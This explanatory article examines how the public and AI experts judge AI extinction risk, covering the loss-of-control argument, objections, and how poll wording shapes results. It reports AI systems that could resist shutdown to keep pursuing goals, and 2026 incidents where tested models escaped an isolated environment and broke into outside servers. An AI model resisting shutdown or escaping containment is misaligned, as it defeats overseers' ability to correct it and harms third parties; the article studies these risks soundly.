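# How non-experts judge whether AI risk is real, and why the long-term outlook can seem hopeless to them

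## The claim that AI could endanger humanity, and three judgements about it

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause a catastrophe for humanity. The term excludes everyday harms such as job losses or fraud. Extinction risk is a narrower term for the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Many surveys ask about more than extinction. For example, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience of a book talk at Harvard about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which would include a future where people survive but have no say over their fate.

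Most people with an opinion on whether AI could endanger humanity are non-experts, meaning that they neither research nor build AI. Even a highly educated person, such as a judge or a surgeon, is a non-expert in this sense. Surveys apply the label "AI expert" to published researchers, conference authors, industry staff and safety specialists. These groups hold different views, so a figure for "experts" means little unless the reader knows which of them answered.

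### The argument in outline

The case for AI risk is that AI may become more capable than humans, its aims may not match ours, and we may then be unable to correct it.

The first step ends in superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. The second step is based on how developers make AI. They train a system rather than write out its aims line by line, and training can leave it pursuing something other than what they intended. Researchers call the problem of making an AI's aims match its developers' intentions "alignment". The third step is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. One reason to expect this is that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so a capable system may resist shutdown whatever its goal is.

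This involves no malice, unlike misuse, the other route to catastrophe. In misuse, people use a powerful AI against their enemies or against everyone, for example by having it help design a pathogen. News reports often don't distinguish between the two.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They support the first by pointing to the steady gains from more computing power and the prospect of AI systems improving AI systems. They add that superintelligence may not be necessary, since millions of human-level AIs in charge of the economy and of weapons could be enough. They support the second by arguing that people and powerful AIs would compete for resources, and that human attempts to control the AIs would also cause conflict. Critics particularly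 dispute the second premise. It is also stronger than necessary, because someone who thinks only that powerful AI *might* destroy humanity already believes in the risk.

The argument never describes how the catastrophe would happen, and people new to it notice this gap quickly. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately set the question aside. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger, conceded that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

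### Ways to reject it

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. Humanity might ban AI research. Powerful systems might have goals that don't lead them to harm people. Or people might reliably detect and disable any system that plans to destroy humanity.

The paper describes a difficulty with each way of avoiding the danger. AI is attracting a lot of talent and money, and so far its capabilities have grown with them. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but every company and country would have something to gain by continuing. We can't easily count on AI to share our aims where interests conflict. Every safety check depends on something fallible, such as a human overseer or an off switch, so small risks add up over time.

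The first way out still has serious defenders. Intelligence may not be a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current methods, doubts that larger language models will ever learn to plan. Cappelen and colleagues are considering the next few thousand years, and they reply that doubts about today's methods bear more on the next few decades. That is a fair reply to someone who says "never", but it does little for someone who only wants to know about their own lifetime.

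People who work in AI also raise blunter objections. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, whether they agreed with nine statements. Among the experts, 42% agreed that AI able to outdo the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who saw AI as a tool also tended to think the risks were overstated. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, and they answered well before the events of 2026, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. The objections themselves are less dated, and they overlap with those in an online list, *taxonomy of ai risk counterarguments*, which nicknames the main camps: "fizzlers" expect that superintelligence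 will not arrive, "how-skeptics" that it could not kill everyone, "why-skeptics" that it would not want to, and "solvabilists" that researchers will fix the problem in time.

Some people accept that AI will be powerful and see this as a point in its favour. Humanity already faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and a superintelligence might deal with all of them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments speakers in the debate rely on, attributes this reasoning to five of them, who conclude that AI is more likely to save humanity from itself than to destroy it. Because this conclusion compares two dangers, it can be true even if AI risk is large.

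Some people also distrust the claim because AI companies make it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, observed in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that investors take a story about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful, which helps a company that needs to raise money. This is a good reason to doubt what a company says about its own products, but not to doubt the three steps, which people with nothing to sell had set out long before.

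### How the claim reached the public

*TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, traces the idea that AI could endanger humanity to the novelists Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, then to the mathematicians Alan Turing in 1951 and Norbert Wiener in 1960. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in his book *Superintelligence*. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many people talked to a capable AI for the first time.

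On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the signatures were meant to show how many experts shared that concern. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed, and neither did Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero.

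In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is its thesis.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skill had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic reported similar break-ins within days, and Meta reported one in August. Journalists wrote that the models had "gone rogue", meaning they had acted beyond their task. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word treats software as a person and hides the real issues, and staff had indeed switched off some safeguards for the tests. On September 8 Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts. One had 24.1 million views two days later, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who helps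 lead alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, as Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. More disclosures followed in October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, noted that OpenAI rated two of the new cases "critical" and had taken months to discover and disclose them.

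### Three judgements

Someone who has followed all this and says "I'm worried about AI" could be talking about whether the risk is real, how likely it is, or whether anything can be done about it. Polls and conversations combine these three judgements, but a person can make each one without having settled the others.

"Real" is the loosest of the three judgements. It can mean only that the chance is above zero, or that the danger deserves attention now. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth held both views, which are compatible. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. A prompted question names AI extinction and asks for a reaction, while an unprompted one asks people to name dangers themselves. A person may say yes to the first without having thought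 of AI when answering the second. Salience, the weight a person gives an issue relative to others, for example when voting, is a separate matter. Many people also say yes out of deference, adopting the belief because people they think more knowledgeable hold it. The 2023 statement, with its long list of professors, encourages such deference.

An estimate of how likely the catastrophe is needs to specify an event, a period and a condition. Hubinger's figure is the probability that everyone dies within a decade. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and they count a drastic, lasting fall in population, or a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices, as a failure to survive. They do not count AI systems merely holding political power. One can compare figures for different periods by converting them to a hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given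 year if it has not happened before. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is a hazard rate of about 1% a year.

Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", a condition that is easy to overlook. A person who expects governments to step in could consistently answer 30% with that assumption and 10% without it.

Estimates also vary widely with small changes in their inputs. Cappelen and colleagues treat their four ways of surviving as layers of protection, all of which must fail before humanity is lost, so the chance of catastrophe is the four chances of failure multiplied together. If each layer has a 90% chance of holding once the ones before it have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%. At 50% each it is 6.25%, and at 10% each about 66%. Nobody has measured any of these inputs. ABC11's *New warnings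 about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports no consensus among experts on how likely any of the scenarios is.

The same arithmetic shows why the third judgement is separate from the other two. Two hypothetical people, Maria and Tom, both think the risk is real and put it at 10%, but Maria thinks nothing can be done about it, while Tom thinks something can. The table gives one set of invented beliefs for each person that would lead to their judgements.

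| Chance that this protects humanity, if everything above it has failed | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough | 90% | 0% |
| Humanity bans the research | 0% | 50% |
| Powerful AI has aims that leave people unharmed | 0% | 50% |
| People detect and disable dangerous systems | 0% | 60% |
| Resulting chance of catastrophe | 10% | 10% |

Maria's hope rests entirely on the barrier existing, which is a fact about nature that no treaty or research programme can change. Tom expects no barrier, and everything that protects him is at least partly up to people. If a campaign raised the chance of a ban from 50% to 75%, his 10% would fall to 5%, while Maria's figure would stay the same. Agreeing that the risk is real and putting it at 10% therefore doesn't settle whether action is worthwhile, because that depends on what accounts for the other 90%.

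Maria is a fatalist in the strict sense, because she believes the outcome is fixed whatever anyone does. But she also thinks there is a 90% chance that humanity will be fine. In conversation, people easily go from saying "there's nothing we can do" to saying "we are going to die", but Maria has no grounds for the second claim.

Tom has what psychologists call efficacy, the belief that a response to a danger exists, that it works, and that he or his society can carry it out. A person may lack any part of this belief. Someone who is sure that a worldwide ban would work, but equally sure that governments will never agree to one, answers no to the third question for reasons quite unlike Maria's.

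Tom's combination of judgements is fairly common among people who warn about AI. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, and in the same essay he proposed a three-part plan for slowing down, with his own company committed to the first part, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. He plainly regards the danger as near and serious but not hopeless, even if one doubts his plan or his motives. The 2023 statement also suggests that the danger is not hopeless, since it gives no probability and the word "mitigating" implies that people can reduce the risk.

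That makes agreement with the statement hard to interpret. Kestin and Soares asked their audience whether they agreed with it and, separately, how probable they thought a catastrophe was and how confident they were in that estimate. They did not ask whether anything would help, so Maria and Tom could have given identical answers.

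## What people tell pollsters, and how the question shapes the answer

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University pollsters asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The headline figure of 73% combines the first two groups.

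Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people had learned within days that leading AI researchers put the odds of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. A poll taken at such a time reflects both settled opinion and reactions to that week's news.

Politico polled more than 2,000 adults in the same month. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain". Another 22% saw a very small chance or none. These answers are about likelihood, not fear, so the headline *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) fits them better than Landymore's "terrified". A high estimate alone also does not make someone a fatalist, though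 Landymore calls the 17% fatalistic.

### Whom people fear and whom they trust

When Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 40% of respondents had that concern but did not choose agents as their greater worry. Misuse was the more common worry, whereas the three-step argument for AI risk is about loss of control.

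A forced-choice question doesn't show how many people fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that most Americans do worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Most Americans doubt that companies or the government will handle AI responsibly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% said not so much, and only 3% said a lot. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. In a May 2026 poll, CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, two thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Voters in an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) trusted neither party to handle the issue.

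Most people who distrust the AI companies don't dismiss their warnings. In Politico's poll, only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. If the Politico and Quinnipiac samples are comparable, at least 48% of adults distrust the leaders but don't attribute their warnings to marketing. Many people may see a company's warning about its own product as more like an admission than an advertisement.

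### Slowing down, stopping and regulating

Support for restraint is broad, but its size depends on the options pollsters offer. When Quinnipiac gave people four statements about what American AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continuing for the sake of the benefits, and 48% chose the pause. Politico's question had no option for people who want companies to slow down but not stop, which probably explains much of the gap between 30% and 48%. The CBS poll from September found that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

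A Fox News poll in December 2025 included the best-known argument for speed in its question. Voters could choose careful development to manage potential risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). "Careful" is an easy word to agree with, but it is still notable that only two in ten chose speed when the question mentioned China.

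Regulation gets the largest majorities. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Eighty-six percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. The second result is more informative because the question included a drawback. But it doesn't show whether people would accept higher prices or losing a lead over China, or whether they think the standards would work.

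Small changes in phrasing move these figures by about ten points. In the spring of 2023, an open letter from technology leaders called for a pause on some AI research. YouGov, a polling company, found 58% to 61% support for it, depending on the version of the question. Rethink Priorities, a research group that runs opinion surveys, then asked 2,444 American adults and found 51% in favour and 25% against. It told respondents that "some" leaders had signed and that others disagreed, while one of YouGov's versions mentioned more than a thousand signers.

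Polls with nearly identical wording can produce different results. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour and 41% against. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question and found 70% in favour and 21% against. ChatGPT was new and opinion may have shifted, or the two samples may have differed, so a gap of this size between two single polls is weak evidence of a trend.

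### The trend since 2021

The longest-running American series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021 the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, a ratio of more than five to one. Roser, who compiled these figures, notes that the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave speech and picture recognition as examples. Those uses are tame, so the change in wording may account for some of the rise in concern.

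Other polling series show that views of AI have not worsened steadily. Gallup found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, however, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

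After that jump, between March and late September 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers and Coxon resigned, yet Quinnipiac's figure went from 55% to 53%. Opinion on the pace of AI barely moved either. In February, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, Pew Research Center, 2026). YouGov (2026) found 65% at the start of June, and an AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Bull, 2026). Most of the people the summer's news could have persuaded may already have thought AI was moving too fast.

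None of these questions mentions extinction, and people can answer all of them with everyday harms in mind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life. Respondents most often expected a negative effect on privacy (69%), followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect than a negative one. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that people's daily worry about AI correlated more strongly with expecting general harm than with expecting extinction. A rise in general worry about AI is therefore poor evidence that fear of extinction is rising.

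### From "concerned" to "likely"

Rethink Priorities pointed out that when people say how "concerned" they are about AI ending the human race, they may be reporting how likely they think it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be, so someone who gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance can sincerely be "very concerned". Quinnipiac's question requires even less, since AI need only "potentially threaten" survival. Roser restates the 73% as the share who believe there is a risk, which is fair if "risk" means any chance worth mentioning.

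Poll questions also supply the words people use to describe their feelings. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 American adults pick any number of words from a list to describe how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". The question was about AI in general, not human survival, but the results suggest that some people who accept the word "concerned" from a pollster would have chosen a milder one if offered a choice.

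Asking whether extinction is likely is a stricter test. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The table lists this result with others from the United States.

| What respondents said or did | Survey | Share |
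|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico, in Landymore, September 2026 | about 67% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | The Argument, in Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
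| AI extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| AI is the single most likely cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

Wording may not explain the whole drop from 73% to 4%, because the rows also differ in date and in who answered. A 2023 YouGov poll allows a cleaner comparison. It found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and 44% thought this very or somewhat likely, so the choice between "concerned" and "likely" made little difference in that poll.

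The time frame did matter that spring. YouGov had set none, so a respondent could be thinking of the year 2500. Rethink Priorities specified one, and the share fell to 22% for 50 years and 9% for 10. It also offered "slightly likely" as an answer, which let people report a small chance. Most respondents chose either that or "not at all likely".

Adding a condition to a question can raise the share of people who agree, just as adding a deadline can lower it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who fully expects proper safeguards could agree with that without being worried.

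### Naming the danger without a prompt

The extinction questions discussed so far were all prompted. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain an unprompted one, in which they had to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". Climate change appeared on 58% of the lists, nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on 42%, pandemics on 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events on 25%. AI appeared on 9%, about as often as natural disasters.

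YouGov had asked the British public a similar question in 2023 but gave them a list to choose from, and 17% picked AI. Climate change scored 38% on YouGov's list, lower than in the free answers, partly because YouGov's respondents mostly chose two causes while nearly all of Rethink Priorities' filled in three. AI scored higher on the list even though respondents chose fewer causes. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the idea plausible only once somebody mentions it, or that they may have thought of it already but feared looking silly. The first explanation would mean that prompted polls partly create the concern they measure, and the second that unprompted polls miss some of it.

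The American poll in the table also let respondents pick only one cause, and 4% picked AI while 42% picked nuclear war. A person who puts extinction by nuclear war at 20% and extinction by AI at 15% would pick nuclear war, and the poll would count that person the same as someone who thinks AI is harmless. The 4% is the share of people who ranked AI first, so it is very weak evidence of how large people think the danger is.

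Unprompted awareness has grown considerably since then. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that publicizes such risks, has repeatedly asked roughly 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. In December 2022, 7% mentioned AI, robots or computers. The share was 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, which followed the rogue-AI reports of summer 2026. In an earlier survey by the same group, 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

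The group warns that some participants do not take its questions seriously and that the 34% means little by itself. With 300 people, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way. But the rise from 24% to 34% is larger than chance would easily produce, and the method stayed the same throughout. The rise is the best sign that the events of 2026 led more Americans to connect AI with extinction, even though their views of its pace and everyday effects did not change.

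More people now name AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction (34%) than told The Argument that extinction from AI is likely (27%). These results are consistent because anyone asked for three possible causes has to write something, even if they think humanity is safe for a million years.

### Middle answers and volunteers

Pollsters also shape results through the answers they offer. Pew's question about concern and excitement has a middle option, and 37% chose it. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In 2026, 52% gave that answer, 39% chose harm and 9% chose good. Quinnipiac offers no middle option, and in its March poll 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. Quinnipiac's question differs in asking about daily life, but the comparison suggests that people in the middle split fairly evenly when they have to choose, and that the "9% positive" in many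 headlines understates how many Americans see something good in AI.

The way a poll describes AI can also affect the answers. In early 2023, Monmouth found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring a hostile robot to mind, while Rethink Priorities offered more answer choices between good and harm. Neither group could say which difference was responsible.

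Poll results also depend on who answers. Quinnipiac phones randomly generated numbers, and Pew, Gallup and Annenberg use panels whose members they recruited at random. Rethink Priorities and the Existential Risk Observatory recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid studies. Researchers can weight such a sample to match the population in age, sex and education, but weighting doesn't correct for people who answer carelessly or as a joke. Roser cites a poll of volunteers in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% did.

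Random answers most distort estimates of how many people hold extreme views. If 5% of a sample clicks at random, a finding that 65% want slower development hardly changes, but a finding that 4% or 9% hold some startling belief about extinction could be mostly noise.

### Very small chances

Pollsters can ask for a probability to avoid the vagueness of "concerned" and "likely", but many people have never had to tell one small probability from another. An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, shows how much this matters. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the experiment in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

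The institute first asked several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, to estimate the chance that various disasters would wipe out humanity by 2100. The median answer was 2% for AI and 5% for all causes together. It then asked the same people again, this time giving them reference points, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying by lightning, and having them complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes.

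The estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000, although nobody had offered these people an argument about AI. If the four layers of protection described by Cappelen and colleagues are equally reliable, a 2% chance of catastrophe means that each layer has about a 62% chance of holding, while a 1 in 30 million chance means that each has about a 98.6% chance. Someone who gives the higher estimate would therefore have real doubts about every safeguard, rather than almost none.

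The 2% may never have been a considered estimate. People who think "very unlikely" may answer 1% or 2% because those are the smallest percentages that come to mind. Karger mentions that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at perhaps 15%.

But the reference points also influence people's answers. When the institute repeated the exercise without the smallest of them, several participants chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me" rather than a specific probability. And 1 in 30 million is an extraordinary claim, since it makes AI ending humanity a hundred times less likely than a given person's death by lightning. The second survey also changed both the examples and the format, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

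The experiment shows that a layperson's "2%" and "1 in 30 million" can express the same belief, roughly "I doubt it". It doesn't show that the lower figure is correct. Any such figure quoted as the public's estimate of extinction risk reflects the format of the question as well as people's opinions. The institute had not run the test on AI researchers or professional forecasters when Karger described it, so it is unknown whether their answers would shift as much.

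### One set of answers, two averages

Even if a poll records exactly what people think, two honest summaries of the answers can differ greatly. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction. Sixty say 0.1%, thirty say 5% and ten say 50%. The median estimate is 0.1%, but the mean is about 6.6%.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by 100. The sixty people who said 0.1% add 6 percentage points to the sum, the thirty who said 5% add 150, and the ten who said 50% add 500. That makes 656, so the mean is about 6.6%. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The 50th and 51st are both 0.1%, so the median is 0.1%. Newspapers could correctly report that the public puts the risk at 6.6%, that it puts the risk at one in a thousand, or that 40% of people see at least a 5% chance.

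The ten people who answered 50% account for more than three quarters of the mean, so the mean depends heavily on how they understood their answer. Some may believe the chance is 50%, while others may only mean that they have no idea. The median would be the same even if those ten had said 90%, though the mean would have risen to about 10.6%.

The ten don't affect the median, but it can jump when a few people near the middle change their answers. If eleven of the sixty had said 5% instead of 0.1%, the median would have risen from 0.1% to 5%, and the mean only from 6.6% to 7.1%. The institute's change of format also affects the median far more than the mean. If the sixty answers of 0.1% became 1 in 30 million, the median would fall to 1 in 30 million, and the mean only from 6.6% to 6.5%.

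Real answers are lopsided in the same way. Kestin and Soares report that among 1,321 AI researchers who answered one such question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, Americans' most common estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. That median is more than seven times the one the Forecasting Research Institute first got for the same date, so laypeople's percentages vary widely between surveys even when the question doesn't mention lightning as a comparison.

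### What holds whatever the wording

The direction of American opinion about AI is much more certain than any single percentage. Roser gathered five surveys that used random samples and very different questions, and in every one more people were negative about AI than positive. The result holds for society and, less strongly, for people's own lives. In Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), 40% expected a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves and 23% a positive one.

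People don't seem to be making these opinions up on the spot, which is a risk when the subject is unfamiliar. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 adults twice, about four months apart, and compared their answers on AI's effect on the country. The correlation was 0.64, where 0 would mean that the first answers were no help in predicting the second, and 1 that people kept exactly the same relative positions. That is respectable for a single survey question. Views about extinction may be less stable, and the numbers people attach to it certainly are.

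Voters in both parties worry about AI, but Democrats worry more. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Annenberg found in the summer that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

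Many people who want AI regulated are not hostile to it, and some like it. Those who used AI most in Annenberg's summer survey were evenly split on whether its effect on the country would be good or bad, yet 63% of them thought the government had done too little. In the spring survey, 43% of the small group who expected a very positive effect agreed, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

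The polls support a more modest claim about extinction than the 73% headline. By the autumn of 2026, most American adults would not dismiss the possibility when a pollster raised it. A few months earlier, around a quarter of voters had called it likely. About a third of one small sample raised it without prompting. The figures for Britain and the Netherlands are lower, and they predate the events that may have moved American opinion. No poll has established what probability the public assigns to extinction, and it is doubtful that most people have one in mind before a pollster asks.

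## Where the public and AI experts differ

AI experts, defined as people who publish or speak at AI conferences, are far more hopeful than the American public that AI will be good for the country. The gap mostly disappears when the question is about catastrophe, and some of the people who build the most advanced systems are more alarmed than the average American.

### Conference speakers and the public

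For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions between August and October 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years and 15% expected a negative one. Among the public, 17% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. The two groups were even further apart about their own lives. 76% of the experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

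Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so Pew Research Center compiled its own list from the authors and speakers at 21 conferences. People on the list had to confirm that they lived in the United States and did work related to AI. The conferences included NeurIPS, a leading research meeting on machine learning, as well as the AI in Finance Summit New York, a healthcare summit and several trade shows. Pew could therefore count an executive who spoke about automating a bank's paperwork as an expert, but not an alignment researcher who took part in none of the 21 events.

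The question was about benefit, not extinction. Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of making the country richer and healthier and a 10% chance of killing everyone could reasonably answer "somewhat positive", since the good outcome is much more likely. The 56% is therefore weak evidence of how many experts believe in AI risk.

On some everyday matters, AI experts were about as concerned as the public. Pew Research Center found that 70% of the experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about bias. Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much. More of the public than the experts were highly concerned about job losses (56% versus 25%), but more of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% versus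 33%).

### What published researchers say about extinction

The best-known expert estimates of extinction risk from AI come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 people answered. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains that each respondent received one of three versions of a question about the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, chosen at random. One version covered future AI advances in general, another added "within the next 100 years", and the third specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

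The general version drew 1,321 answers, with the median of 5% and mean of 16.2% that Kestin and Soares cite. The median was also 5% for the 100-year version, but it was 10% for the version about control, even though extinction through loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected researchers' answers, as it does the public's. The figures are best read as "somewhere around 5% or 10%".

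These answers suggest that many AI researchers consider the danger real. IFLScience quotes the researchers' paper as finding that between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave more than a 10% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small share of that probability, so the answers don't show that researchers mainly have extinction in mind.

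On this question, it is hard to say whether experts or the public are more worried. The researchers' median was 5%, while Rethink Priorities got a median of 15% from the American public and the Forecasting Research Institute got 2%.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024. In October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon" and had posted nothing newer on the group's blog by mid-April 2026.

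Other experts have since given higher numbers for a less extreme event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 international AI experts in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, the experts judged that 18 of 24 types of risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A few bad cyberattacks could cause losses that large without threatening humanity, so this result isn't comparable to the 5%, although a headline about "catastrophic AI risk" could refer to either.

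### Researchers' worries in their own words

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", then read the 3,718 written answers and sorted them by topic. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which covered answers such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", came to 3.4%, below hype at 5.1%.

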